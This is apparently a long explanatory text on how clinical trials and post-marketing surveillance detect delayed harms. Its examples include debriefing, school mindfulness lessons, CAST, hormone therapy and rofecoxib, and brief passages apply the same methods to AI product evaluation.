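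Distress after a trauma often fades without treatment, and Stileman and Jones's own analysis suggests how misleading this can be. They pooled 21 studies of work-related trauma, with 3,744 participants, and compared the results by type of study. Results are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean fewer PTSD symptoms.

| Type of study | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
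| Before and after debriefing, no control group | −1.78 | −2.93 to −0.64 |
| Control group, not randomised | −0.19 | −0.45 to 0.06 |
| Randomised trial | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.10 |

Judged by the top row, debriefing would be among the most powerful treatments in psychology. In randomised trials the effect nearly vanishes.

Two trials that followed patients for longer raised the possibility of harm. In a trial of burns patients published by Jonathan Bisson and colleagues in 1997, 26% of those who were debriefed had PTSD 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. In the other trial, of people injured in road accidents, those who started with severe symptoms were still ill three years later if they had been debriefed, while those who had not been debriefed had mostly recovered. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded that debriefing was no better than doing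 nothing or giving people information, and possibly worse. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians not to offer it.

Defenders of debriefing think clinicians dismissed it too quickly. As Stileman and Jones explain, the debriefed patients in both trials happened to have worse injuries than the controls. When researchers adjusted for this, the apparent harm disappeared in the burns trial and became marginal in the road accident trial. Neither trial tested the method Mitchell had designed, which was for teams who already worked together. Facilitators instead went through the event in detail with individual patients. They often lacked training, and some sessions lasted under an hour.

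These objections are reasonable and leave the case for harm unproven, but they give less support to the claim that debriefing works. Stileman and Jones found no clear benefit even among the workers it was meant for. When they looked only at single-session debriefings, they found a small benefit (−0.19), but that subgroup included studies without random assignment, and the pooled results showed signs that small studies with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. For outcomes at seven months or more, the estimate was slightly in the direction of harm (0.07, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.25). The analysis also covered only trauma at work, so it doesn't show whether an injured patient alone in hospital is better off without a debriefing.

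### Mental health lessons for whole classes

Schools have tried to intervene even earlier by teaching whole classes to handle distress, including the many pupils who are well. WISE Teens, an Australian programme, adapted dialectical behaviour therapy, which was developed for people with severe difficulty managing their emotions. A 2023 paper by Lauren Harvey and colleagues compared more than 1,000 young teenagers who took either the eight-week course or their usual classes. Straight after the course, those who had taken it reported more depression and anxiety than the others, and worse relationships with their parents. Most of these differences had faded by a later follow-up, but relationships with parents were still worse.

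MYRIAD, a much larger British trial, tested mindfulness lessons, which teach pupils to direct their attention and to notice thoughts and feelings without immediately reacting. The researchers randomly assigned 85 schools, with 8,376 pupils aged about 11 to 14, either to teach mindfulness or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. In the mindfulness schools, teachers gave ten lessons of 30 to 50 minutes.

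A year later, the lessons had made no difference to the main outcomes. The groups were within about 0.02 standard deviations of each other on risk of depression, behaviour and well-being. In a separate analysis, pupils who already had a high risk of mental health problems did slightly worse with the lessons than without them.

*Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways such lessons might do harm. They may lead vulnerable pupils to pay more attention to painful feelings without teaching them well enough how to cope, or they may not suit pupils who need individual help. Jones and colleagues consider the evidence for the first idea weak. The lessons might also do harm by displacing other teaching, since in 42% of the participating classes they replaced some or all of the school's existing teaching on relationships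 and health.

The pupils had mixed opinions of the lessons and did very little of the practice at home. The adults were more approving. Two years on, in the larger of the trial's two intakes, teachers whose schools had the programme reported less stress and rated their school's leadership, staff attitudes and general atmosphere more highly. Some of this may be a real benefit, since the teachers had taken a mindfulness course themselves, but they also knew which group their school was in, which may have influenced their answers. A head who asked the staff about the programme could have heard a good report while the pupils gained nothing.

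### Five tests out of 62

Some researchers and journalists cite MYRIAD and WISE Teens together as evidence that mental health lessons can make teenagers worse. One reply is that only five of MYRIAD's 62 statistical tests favoured the control group. Whether five is a lot depends on how many would be expected to by chance.

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless but harmless programme therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

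1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 14% for three tests and 96% for 62. A trial that measures enough things will almost certainly find something. This is the multiple testing problem, and it is why a list of significant harms means little until we know how many comparisons the researchers made.

If the MYRIAD programme had no effect, 62 tests would give about three false alarms on average, of which only one or two should favour the control group. If the tests were independent, five or more would favour it about 2% of the time. Five out of 62 is therefore somewhat more than we would expect from chance, which makes the reply weaker than it first sounds. But the tests were not independent. A pupil who has a bad week will score worse on depression, anxiety and well-being all at once, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. The true probability must therefore be higher than 2%, and the count alone can't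 settle the question.

Researchers can correct for multiple testing by demanding stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 62 tests gives about 0.08%. But a threshold that strict will also hide real harms of modest size. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) helps clarify when to correct by separating joint hypotheses from the individual ones that make them up. "These lessons harm pupils in some way" is a joint claim, and it needs a correction if any one of 62 results would count as proof. Someone who named a single claim in advance, such as "These lessons increase depression in pupils who are already at risk", and tested it once could use the ordinary 5% threshold. Much of the argument about school lessons comes from people finding a pattern in the results and then treating it as if they had predicted it.

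Positive results need the same caution. At the two-year follow-up, Jones and colleagues found that pupils in the larger intake who had had the lessons scored one point higher on a well-being scale, but this was also one significant result among many. They conclude that the small negative effects had "washed out" by then. That may be right, but the pandemic disrupted the follow-up, and they reached only 44% of the mindfulness pupils in that intake and 40% of the others. They filled in the missing answers by assuming that the data they had could account for who dropped out. If struggling pupils were more likely to drop out for reasons nobody recorded, the follow-up could have missed a lasting harm.

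Together, the two studies provide modest evidence that some lessons upset some pupils for a while. They provide much stronger evidence that teaching every pupil these skills does little good, which is itself a drawback when the lessons replace something else.

### Do satisfied patients do better?

Hospitals and insurers regularly ask patients how satisfied they are, and some health systems tie payments to the answers. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), by Joshua Fenton and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, used a national survey of more than 50,000 American adults to examine how patients' satisfaction related to their later health. The survey asked how well their doctors listened, explained things and showed respect, whether the doctors spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall.

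Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and spent about 9% more on prescription drugs. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up, with a confidence interval from 5% to 53%. The researchers adjusted for age, illnesses and people's own ratings of their health. When they left out people in poor health, the gap grew. One explanation they offered was that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm.

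Critics replied that serious illness could explain both the high ratings and the deaths. Doctors and nurses often give more time and attention to seriously ill patients, who may rate their care highly and then die of their illness. Researchers can adjust for diagnoses, but survey data will miss much of what a doctor notices at the bedside. Others objected that the survey asked about a whole year of care, so it could not connect a patient's rating with any particular treatment.

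Many other studies point in the opposite direction. Doyle, Lennox and Bell reviewed 55 of them in 2013 and found that better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care. In American hospital data, higher patient ratings were associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. Like Fenton's study, these studies can't show cause and effect. A well-run hospital may be both pleasant and safe, and patients who are recovering quickly may rate their care more generously.

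The disagreement is easier to understand if we consider what patients can judge. They can tell whether a nurse came when they rang and whether anyone explained how to take the pills. Both could affect recovery, so ratings of them probably carry some information about health. But a patient who asks for a scan and then has surgery for something harmless that it turned up may remain grateful to the doctor who ordered the scan, believing it caught a dangerous problem in time.

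## Which trial designs reveal a delayed harm?

To find out whether such scans do more good than harm, researchers could randomly assign patients to get a scan or not, then count deaths and surgical complications in both groups for several years. The harms they could detect would depend on the details of the trial's design.

### Whom to compare, and for how long

A control group reveals harm that would otherwise look like bad luck. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman write that the death rate in CAST's opening weeks seemed higher than expected, but nobody could tell how much of it the drugs had caused because there was no placebo group in those weeks.

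Trials that measure outcomes such as death, instead of surrogates such as exercise capacity, expose harm from treatments that also do something useful. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, improves heart function and lets patients exercise more. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) reports that 30% of patients on milrinone died in the PROMISE trial, compared with 24% on placebo. A trial that measured only exercise would have made the drug look good.

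Some harms take years to appear. Observational studies suggested that beta-carotene, a nutrient found in carrots, might prevent lung cancer. A Finnish trial gave about 29,000 male smokers either beta-carotene or a placebo, and took several years to collect enough cases. By the end, 3.3% of the men on beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 2.8% of those on placebo. Many scientists were unconvinced, but a second trial in smokers and asbestos workers soon found a similar increase.

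Long follow-up can also hide an early harm if researchers report only the final total. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in about 2,700 women with heart disease, women on hormones had 1.8 times the placebo group's risk of coronary disease after one year. Over the full four years the risks were almost equal, so that figure alone would have hidden a possible danger in the first year.

People harmed by a treatment may be the first to stop it. Suppose 1,000 people start a treatment, and 200 of them feel worse and stop. Sixty of those 200 later relapse, as do 140 of the 800 who continue and 175 of the 1,000 people in the control group. A researcher who counts only the people who continued will find a relapse rate of 17.5%, the same as in the control group. Counting everyone assigned to the treatment, which is called intention-to-treat analysis, gives 20% and reveals the harm. This keeps the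 comparison fair because people are assigned at random, whereas they choose whether to continue. The faithful pill-takers in the Coronary Drug Project showed how misleading comparisons based on that choice can be.

Intention-to-treat analysis makes harm look smaller when many people ignore their assignment. If 80% of the treatment group use the treatment and 30% of the control group get it elsewhere, use differs by only 50 percentage points, and the measured harm will be roughly half the true harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by the control group among the main threats to AI trials. A result of "no harm" therefore means little without a record of how many people in each group used the treatment.

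In a blinded assessment, the person judging the outcome does not know who got which treatment. This exposes harm that a hopeful assessor might overlook. For example, a psychologist who believes in a therapy might score a borderline patient as recovered. Such errors are much more likely when assessors judge mood or skill than when they record deaths. Participants always know whether they talked to a counsellor, but researchers can remove that information from test papers and interview transcripts before anyone scores them.

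### Harm that spreads to other people

Some help affects people who never received it. If half the pupils in a class take a course that makes them dwell on their worries, they may pass those worries on to their classmates. Both halves then get worse, so comparing them hides the harm. Cluster randomisation deals with this by assigning everyone in a school, clinic or village to the same trial group, as in the MYRIAD trial of 85 schools.

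These trials need more people, because pupils in the same school tend to resemble each other. If each cluster has *m* people, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters, a trial needs

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many people as one that assigns individuals. MYRIAD had about 99 pupils per school. If *ρ* were 0.02, the multiplier would be almost 3, so its 8,376 pupils would provide about as much information as 2,800 assigned one by one.

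Researchers can also directly measure whether a chatbot's effects spread to patients without access to it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group, then gave a random selection of the exposed doctors' patients access to a medical chatbot. Comparing the exposed doctors' patients with and without access shows how access affected the patients who had it. Comparing the exposed doctors' patients who lacked access with the unexposed doctors' patients can show whether the chatbot changed how doctors treated patients who didn't have it.

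### Asking people to stop

When a treatment is popular, researchers may struggle to find people who have never tried it. A withdrawal trial starts with current users and randomly assigns some of them to stop. If those who stop do better than those who continue, the treatment was probably harming its users.

The opposite result is harder to interpret. ANTLER, a British trial published in 2021, enrolled 478 patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. The researchers randomly assigned them either to continue or to switch gradually to a placebo. Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed into depression, compared with 39% of those who continued.

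The simplest explanation is that the drugs were preventing depression. But stopping an antidepressant can itself cause anxiety, poor sleep and low mood, so some apparent relapses may have been withdrawal reactions. Long use may also have left patients more vulnerable than if they had never started, which would be a delayed harm. ANTLER could not test this because everyone in it had taken the drugs for a long time.

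Researchers can better distinguish withdrawal from relapse by lowering the dose slowly and following people well beyond the usual withdrawal period. Symptoms that start within days and fade over the next few weeks suggest withdrawal, while symptoms that first appear months later are more likely to be a relapse. Some patients have withdrawal symptoms for much longer, so timing doesn't always show which it is.

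Withdrawal symptoms bias the result by making stopping look worse than it is. If people do better after stopping despite those symptoms, the evidence of harm is stronger. The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which people stopped using AI. However, a withdrawal trial can miss the people who were harmed most, because they may have stopped the treatment before the trial began.

### How many people a trial needs

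A trial with too few people can easily miss a real harm. To compare two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value of *z*_α depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. *z*_β depends on the chance they want of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance. With those choices, the first bracket squared is 7.84.

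For a common harm, take the earlier example in which 20% of people fail to recover without help and 30% fail to recover with it:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² = 290 per group.

For an uncommon harm, suppose that help raises the risk of a serious injury from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 per group.

The second trial needs about 80 times as many people, even though the help doubles the risk. Researchers would expect only about 70 injuries among its 47,000 participants. The formula gives about the same total for any rare harm that doubles in frequency, so the rarer the harm, the more people researchers must follow.

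The formula also helps explain why the WHI's result for coronary disease was so uncertain. At the rates in the trial's first report, a five-year study would need about 20,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, but the WHI had about 8,300.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

Researchers use surrogates because they can save years. For one type of early breast cancer, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to die or have their cancer return. If the earlier measure reliably predicts a treatment's effect on survival, patients could get a good drug much sooner.

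In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do. A trial that finds an effect on the surrogate should be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* summarises the criteria. The surrogate must affect the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must carry through to the average outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the link between surrogate and outcome must be the same in both groups. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *T* the treatment, this means

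P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

A surrogate passes this test if, once we know someone's surrogate value, also knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this test in CAST. A patient whose extra beats had stopped on flecainide was in more danger than one whose extra beats had stopped for some other reason, because the drug affected the heart in other ways.

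*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that an early measure can mislead even if it correlates perfectly with the later outcome within each group. One of its examples is polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 untreated people develop polyps, and 20 of those 400 get cancer. Among 1,000 people given a drug, only 300 develop polyps but 24 get cancer, because the drug mainly prevents harmless polyps and makes the dangerous ones worse. Only people with polyps get cancer in either group, yet the drug reduces polyps by a quarter while increasing cancer by a fifth.

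Those numbers are invented, but something similar happened with hormone therapy. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Combined hormones also lower cholesterol, yet women who took them in the WHI had more heart disease. Baker and Kramer suggest that hormones may cause harm in another way, such as by making blood more likely to clot.

Statisticians call the worst version of this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule this out. One is that treated people do no worse than untreated people with the same surrogate value. A delayed harm that bypasses the surrogate breaks this condition, and researchers can't detect that by measuring the surrogate alone.

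Trial-level validation is a more practical test. Researchers collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on both and plot the two effects as a single point. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial can predict the effect on the outcome. Researchers usually summarise the fit with *R*², the share of variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.

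Buyse and colleagues describe two breast cancer surrogates that performed very differently. The first was having no cancer left in the tissue that surgeons removed after drug treatment. Patients with this result had less than half the rate of later recurrence, progression or death than other patients did, so it predicted an individual's prospects very well. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, its *R*² was only 0.03, so a drug that cleared more tumours did not predictably keep more patients free of the disease. The second surrogate, survival without the disease returning, had an *R*² of 0.85 for overall survival across eight trials, after the researchers excluded one unusual trial.

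One reason for such a gap is that patients who start out healthier tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation even if changing one has no effect on the other. Doctors also react to surrogates, and if they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may eventually do as well as the others.

A validated surrogate can also stop working. In advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease worsened once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an *R*² of 0.46. By then, doctors had more drugs to offer after the disease worsened, which may have weakened the link. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* cites a German standard under which a correlation between treatment effects is strong at 0.85 or more and weak at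 0.7 or less. An *R*² of 0.46 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, so the surrogate went from strong to weak by that standard.

Regulators often accept surrogates with much less support. According to Emory University, researchers examined 37 surrogates that the FDA lists as possible grounds for approving drugs for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published meta-analysis of the link with any clinical outcome.

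Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies trial-level validation to AI products. Developers often use automated tests, or evals, to score a new version's responses before release. Schultzberg argues that developers can't justify skipping an experiment with users just because those scores agree with human graders. They need evidence from many past changes that a better eval score predicted a better result for users.

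Random error can hide a link between the results of evals and those of user experiments. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true *R*² is 0.6, but error in both sets of results reduces the observed figure to 0.24. But when Schultzberg tested the method on 183 changes from an archive of experiments by the website Upworthy, the link was weak even though the measurements were precise, and the method would have required an experiment for every change.

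Using imperfect surrogates can still be reasonable. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on experiments at Netflix, acknowledges that early and late effects can diverge because novelty wears off or people tire of clickbait. It concludes that running more and shorter tests can still be worth the loss of accuracy. That makes sense for a company choosing among many small changes, where mistakes may average out, but it is much less persuasive when one mistake could seriously injure people.

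### Looking at the results early

If a treatment is killing people, researchers should find out before the planned end of the trial. Large medical trials therefore usually have an independent data monitoring board that examines the results along the way and can recommend stopping. Generally, only the board sees outcomes separately for each treatment, so that early trends do not influence the doctors running the trial.

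Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. DeMets and colleagues calculate that if a treatment neither helps nor harms, five checks at the usual 5% threshold have nearly a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The chance would be 23% if the checks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data.

Statisticians correct for this with stopping boundaries. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, and compare the result with a threshold. A single test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.96. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes two common methods that keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every check, while the O'Brien–Fleming method uses a threshold that starts very high and falls with each check. For five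 evenly spaced checks, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at check *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Check | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming method makes it hard to stop a trial because of a few early events, and leaves the final threshold close to 1.96. Both methods originally required a fixed schedule of analyses. A later approach, alpha spending, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false positive among the analyses as evidence accumulates, so a board can meet whenever it needs to. CAST used this approach.

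Early trends sometimes reverse. In ISIS-1, a trial of the drug atenolol after heart attacks, early results showed more deaths on the drug, by about two standard errors. The board let the trial continue, and the final results from 16,000 patients showed 15% fewer deaths on atenolol. Stopping at the first bad sign could have deprived future patients of an effective treatment.

Even so, boards often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. If a trial shows that a new drug works, doctors will give it to many people, so the evidence has to be strong. If the drug is probably harmful, participants gain little by taking it longer to make the proof more convincing. In MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the threshold for stopping early was 3.5 standard errors for benefit but only 2.6 for harm at first, falling to 2.3.

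The argument is weaker for a treatment already in wide use, since doctors may not give it up without convincing evidence. It is also weaker if the treatment relieves symptoms. The PROMISE board let the milrinone trial continue after a survival benefit had become unlikely, partly because some patients might accept a higher risk of death for a better daily life. To make that choice, they would need to know how large the risk was.

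This asymmetry should matter for AI trials too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. That would raise the number of people needed per group from 290 to about 490 for the common harm above. The stricter threshold is sensible for claims that AI helps people, but applying it to every claim of harm would make harmful effects easier to miss.

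### What CAST's board did

CAST's investigators originally planned a one-sided test for benefit at the 5% level. According to DeMets and Friedman, the investigators reasoned that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that no board would let a harmful trial run long enough to prove it. In March 1987, before the first patient joined, the board voted to tighten the threshold for benefit to 2.5%. It also added an equally strict boundary for harm, which it made advisory so that members could use their judgment.

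In January 1988 the board decided to stay partly blinded. Members would see results for two coded groups without knowing which was taking the drugs, though they could ask at any time. By September, 3 of 576 patients in one group and 19 of 571 in the other had died suddenly. The board did not ask which group was taking the drugs. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the trial had planned for, so the board made no recommendation and agreed to meet again in six months.

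The group with 19 deaths was taking the drugs, and the difference had crossed the advisory boundary for harm. The decision looks like a serious mistake in hindsight, but some deaths had not yet reached the central database. With those included, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was worrying but did not cross the boundary. The trial's coordinating centre raised the alarm in January 1989. The board learned which group was which on 2 March, asked clinics to search for unreported deaths, and recommended stopping the two drugs in April.

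The board stayed blinded to keep its judgments objective, so it could not tell whether nineteen deaths against three meant that the drugs were saving lives or killing people. Those possibilities call for different levels of caution. If members had known the answer, they would have had good reason to order the search for missing deaths in September, although the fuller count might still not have persuaded them to stop the trial. Many specialists now recommend that boards see unblinded results throughout a trial.

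The board faced the same choice in CAST-II. In April 1991, it saw that 12 patients in one group and 3 in the other had died suddenly in their first two weeks of treatment. This time the board unblinded itself at once and learned that the 12 patients had been taking moricizine. The deaths had not crossed the harm boundary, so the board let the trial continue for three more months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the main stage had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, so the board recommended stopping the trial.

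### What a good trial can still miss

Money is the most obvious limit. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* cites median cost estimates of up to $21.4 million for a late-stage drug trial. Funding also tends to end before slow harms appear. A three-year grant could not have paid for Joan McCord's follow-up thirty years after the Cambridge-Somerville counsellors left.

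Dropout can hide a harm even when the groups were perfectly matched at the start. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people fail to recover with help and 20 of 100 fail without it. If 13 of the 30 stop answering questionnaires, researchers will see 17 failures among the remaining 87 people, or about 20%, and conclude that the help had no effect. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on people's use of AI over time, warns that scheduled sessions over a long period cause people to drop out. It adds that participants who know researchers are reading their conversations may use a chatbot differently.

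The people who join a trial may also differ from those who use the help later. CAST enrolled only patients who had tolerated the drugs at first, and the WHI enrolled many women well past the usual age for starting hormones. AI trials often recruit people who are already comfortable with the technology and give them short, artificial tasks. The AI may also change during the study. Researchers can keep using one version, but if a harm takes two years to develop, hardly anyone else may still be using that version by the time they have measured the harm.

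A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. Researchers who measure whether an AI tutor raises test scores won't learn that pupils have stopped asking each other for help. Measuring everything doesn't solve this, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. In CAST, counting all deaths could reveal that a drug was killing people even if nobody had guessed how. There is no equally simple count for skills people slowly lose or treatment they never seek.

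## How are harms found after a treatment is in wide use?

When a medicine goes on sale, its maker has often tested it on fewer than two thousand people. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted how many people had taken at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A harm that affects one user in 5,000 will probably not appear in groups that small, but it will hurt about 200 people if a million take the medicine.

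### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of the people who take it. If *n* people take it, the chance that none of them has liver failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after zero cases, statisticians ask what value of *p* would make such a lucky result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without a disaster. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

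By the same rule, zero cases among 1,787 people is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 600. For the typical orphan medicine, the limit is one in 111. Slow harms are even harder to rule out. An international guideline asks for only 100 people to have taken a long-term medicine for a full year, so a harm that takes a year to appear could affect 3% of users without anyone seeing a case. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 82% of ordinary long-term medicines and 35% of orphan ones met that standard.

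The rule also assumes that researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many people and for how long. The rule doesn't work for heart attacks or depression, because any large trial will include some cases whether or not the treatment causes them.

### A harm that doctors could recognise

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It had a reputation for being unusually safe because even large overdoses rarely killed anyone. Many pregnant women took it for insomnia or nausea. In late 1961, Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked it to babies born with very short or missing limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. By common estimates, thalidomide had harmed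 more than 10,000 children worldwide.

This harm was delayed, and it fell on someone other than the person the pill had helped to sleep. Doctors could still recognise it because such limb defects were so rare that most of them had never seen a case. Several cases appeared in one city within a few months, and the mothers turned out to have taken the same drug, but recognising the harm still took four years.

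Thalidomide often harmed babies whose mothers took it during the few weeks of pregnancy when limbs form. A trial could have found this harm only by including women at that stage, so a larger trial would not necessarily have helped.

### How reporting systems work

After thalidomide, governments set up spontaneous reporting systems, through which anyone, including doctors, pharmacists and patients, can report a suspected drug reaction to a regulator or to the manufacturer. Britain's Yellow Card scheme started in 1964, and the World Health Organization's database holds reports from 1968 onwards. A usable report identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Good reports also include the patient's medical history, the dates, test results and what happened after the patient stopped the drug.

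The EU's database of suspected side effects, EudraVigilance, received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Patients sent about 6% of them directly. Several reports can be about the same person because doctors and companies send updates.

Nobody can read that many reports looking for patterns, so regulators screen them by computer. One common method uses the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. These figures are invented:

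| | Liver injury | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 6 | *b* = 194 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 600 | *d* = 59,400 | 60,000 |

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (6/200) ÷ (600/60,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3.

Liver injury makes up three times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, so its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) defines a signal as at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug made no difference. Here we would expect about two reports of liver injury, but there are six. Chi-squared is 6.1 with the usual correction for small numbers, so the result counts as a signal.

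### Why a signal is not proof

The table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Those 200 reports could come from ten thousand users or ten million, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury. The PRR can also change even if the risk stays the same. Suppose a news story about a harmless rash prompts 200 more people to report one. Liver injury now accounts for 6 of the drug's 400 reports, the PRR falls to 1.5 and the signal disappears, although the number of people with liver injury is the same.

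Other signals come from the illness the drug treats. When Evans and colleagues tested their method on 15 new drugs in the Yellow Card database, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and the remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The known reactions show that the method picks up real harms.

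Someone then has to read the reports behind each new signal to check whether the reaction started after the patient began taking the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and whether it had another obvious cause. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticizes the many researchers who skip this step and publish the ratios as if they showed cause and effect.

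Regulators discard most potential signals of harm. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals for the medicines it monitors. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some from national regulators, and 26 of those led to new product information. Reports were also central to identifying the danger that a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, posed to elderly people, some of whom needed hospital treatment.

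### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. European and American regulators approved it in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004.

The first strong evidence of harm came from VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with the older painkiller naproxen in people with rheumatoid arthritis. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports that the overall risk of cardiovascular events was 2.37 times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06).

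VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Many people accepted the second explanation when the results came out in 2000. It was unlikely, because naproxen would have had to prevent more than half of all cardiovascular events, much more than aspirin does. Regulators added a warning to the label in 2002, but doctors continued to prescribe the drug.

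The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps by comparing the drug with a placebo in 2,587 people. The drug did prevent polyps, but 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, as *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer* reports. That is about one extra person harmed for every 64 treated. The relative risk was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11, according to *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention*. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment.

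Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, apply the excess cardiovascular risk found in the APPROVe trial to all 80 million rofecoxib users and estimate a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. This estimate is probably far too high, because people in APPROVe took the drug for years, while doctors also prescribed it for short-term and menstrual pain.

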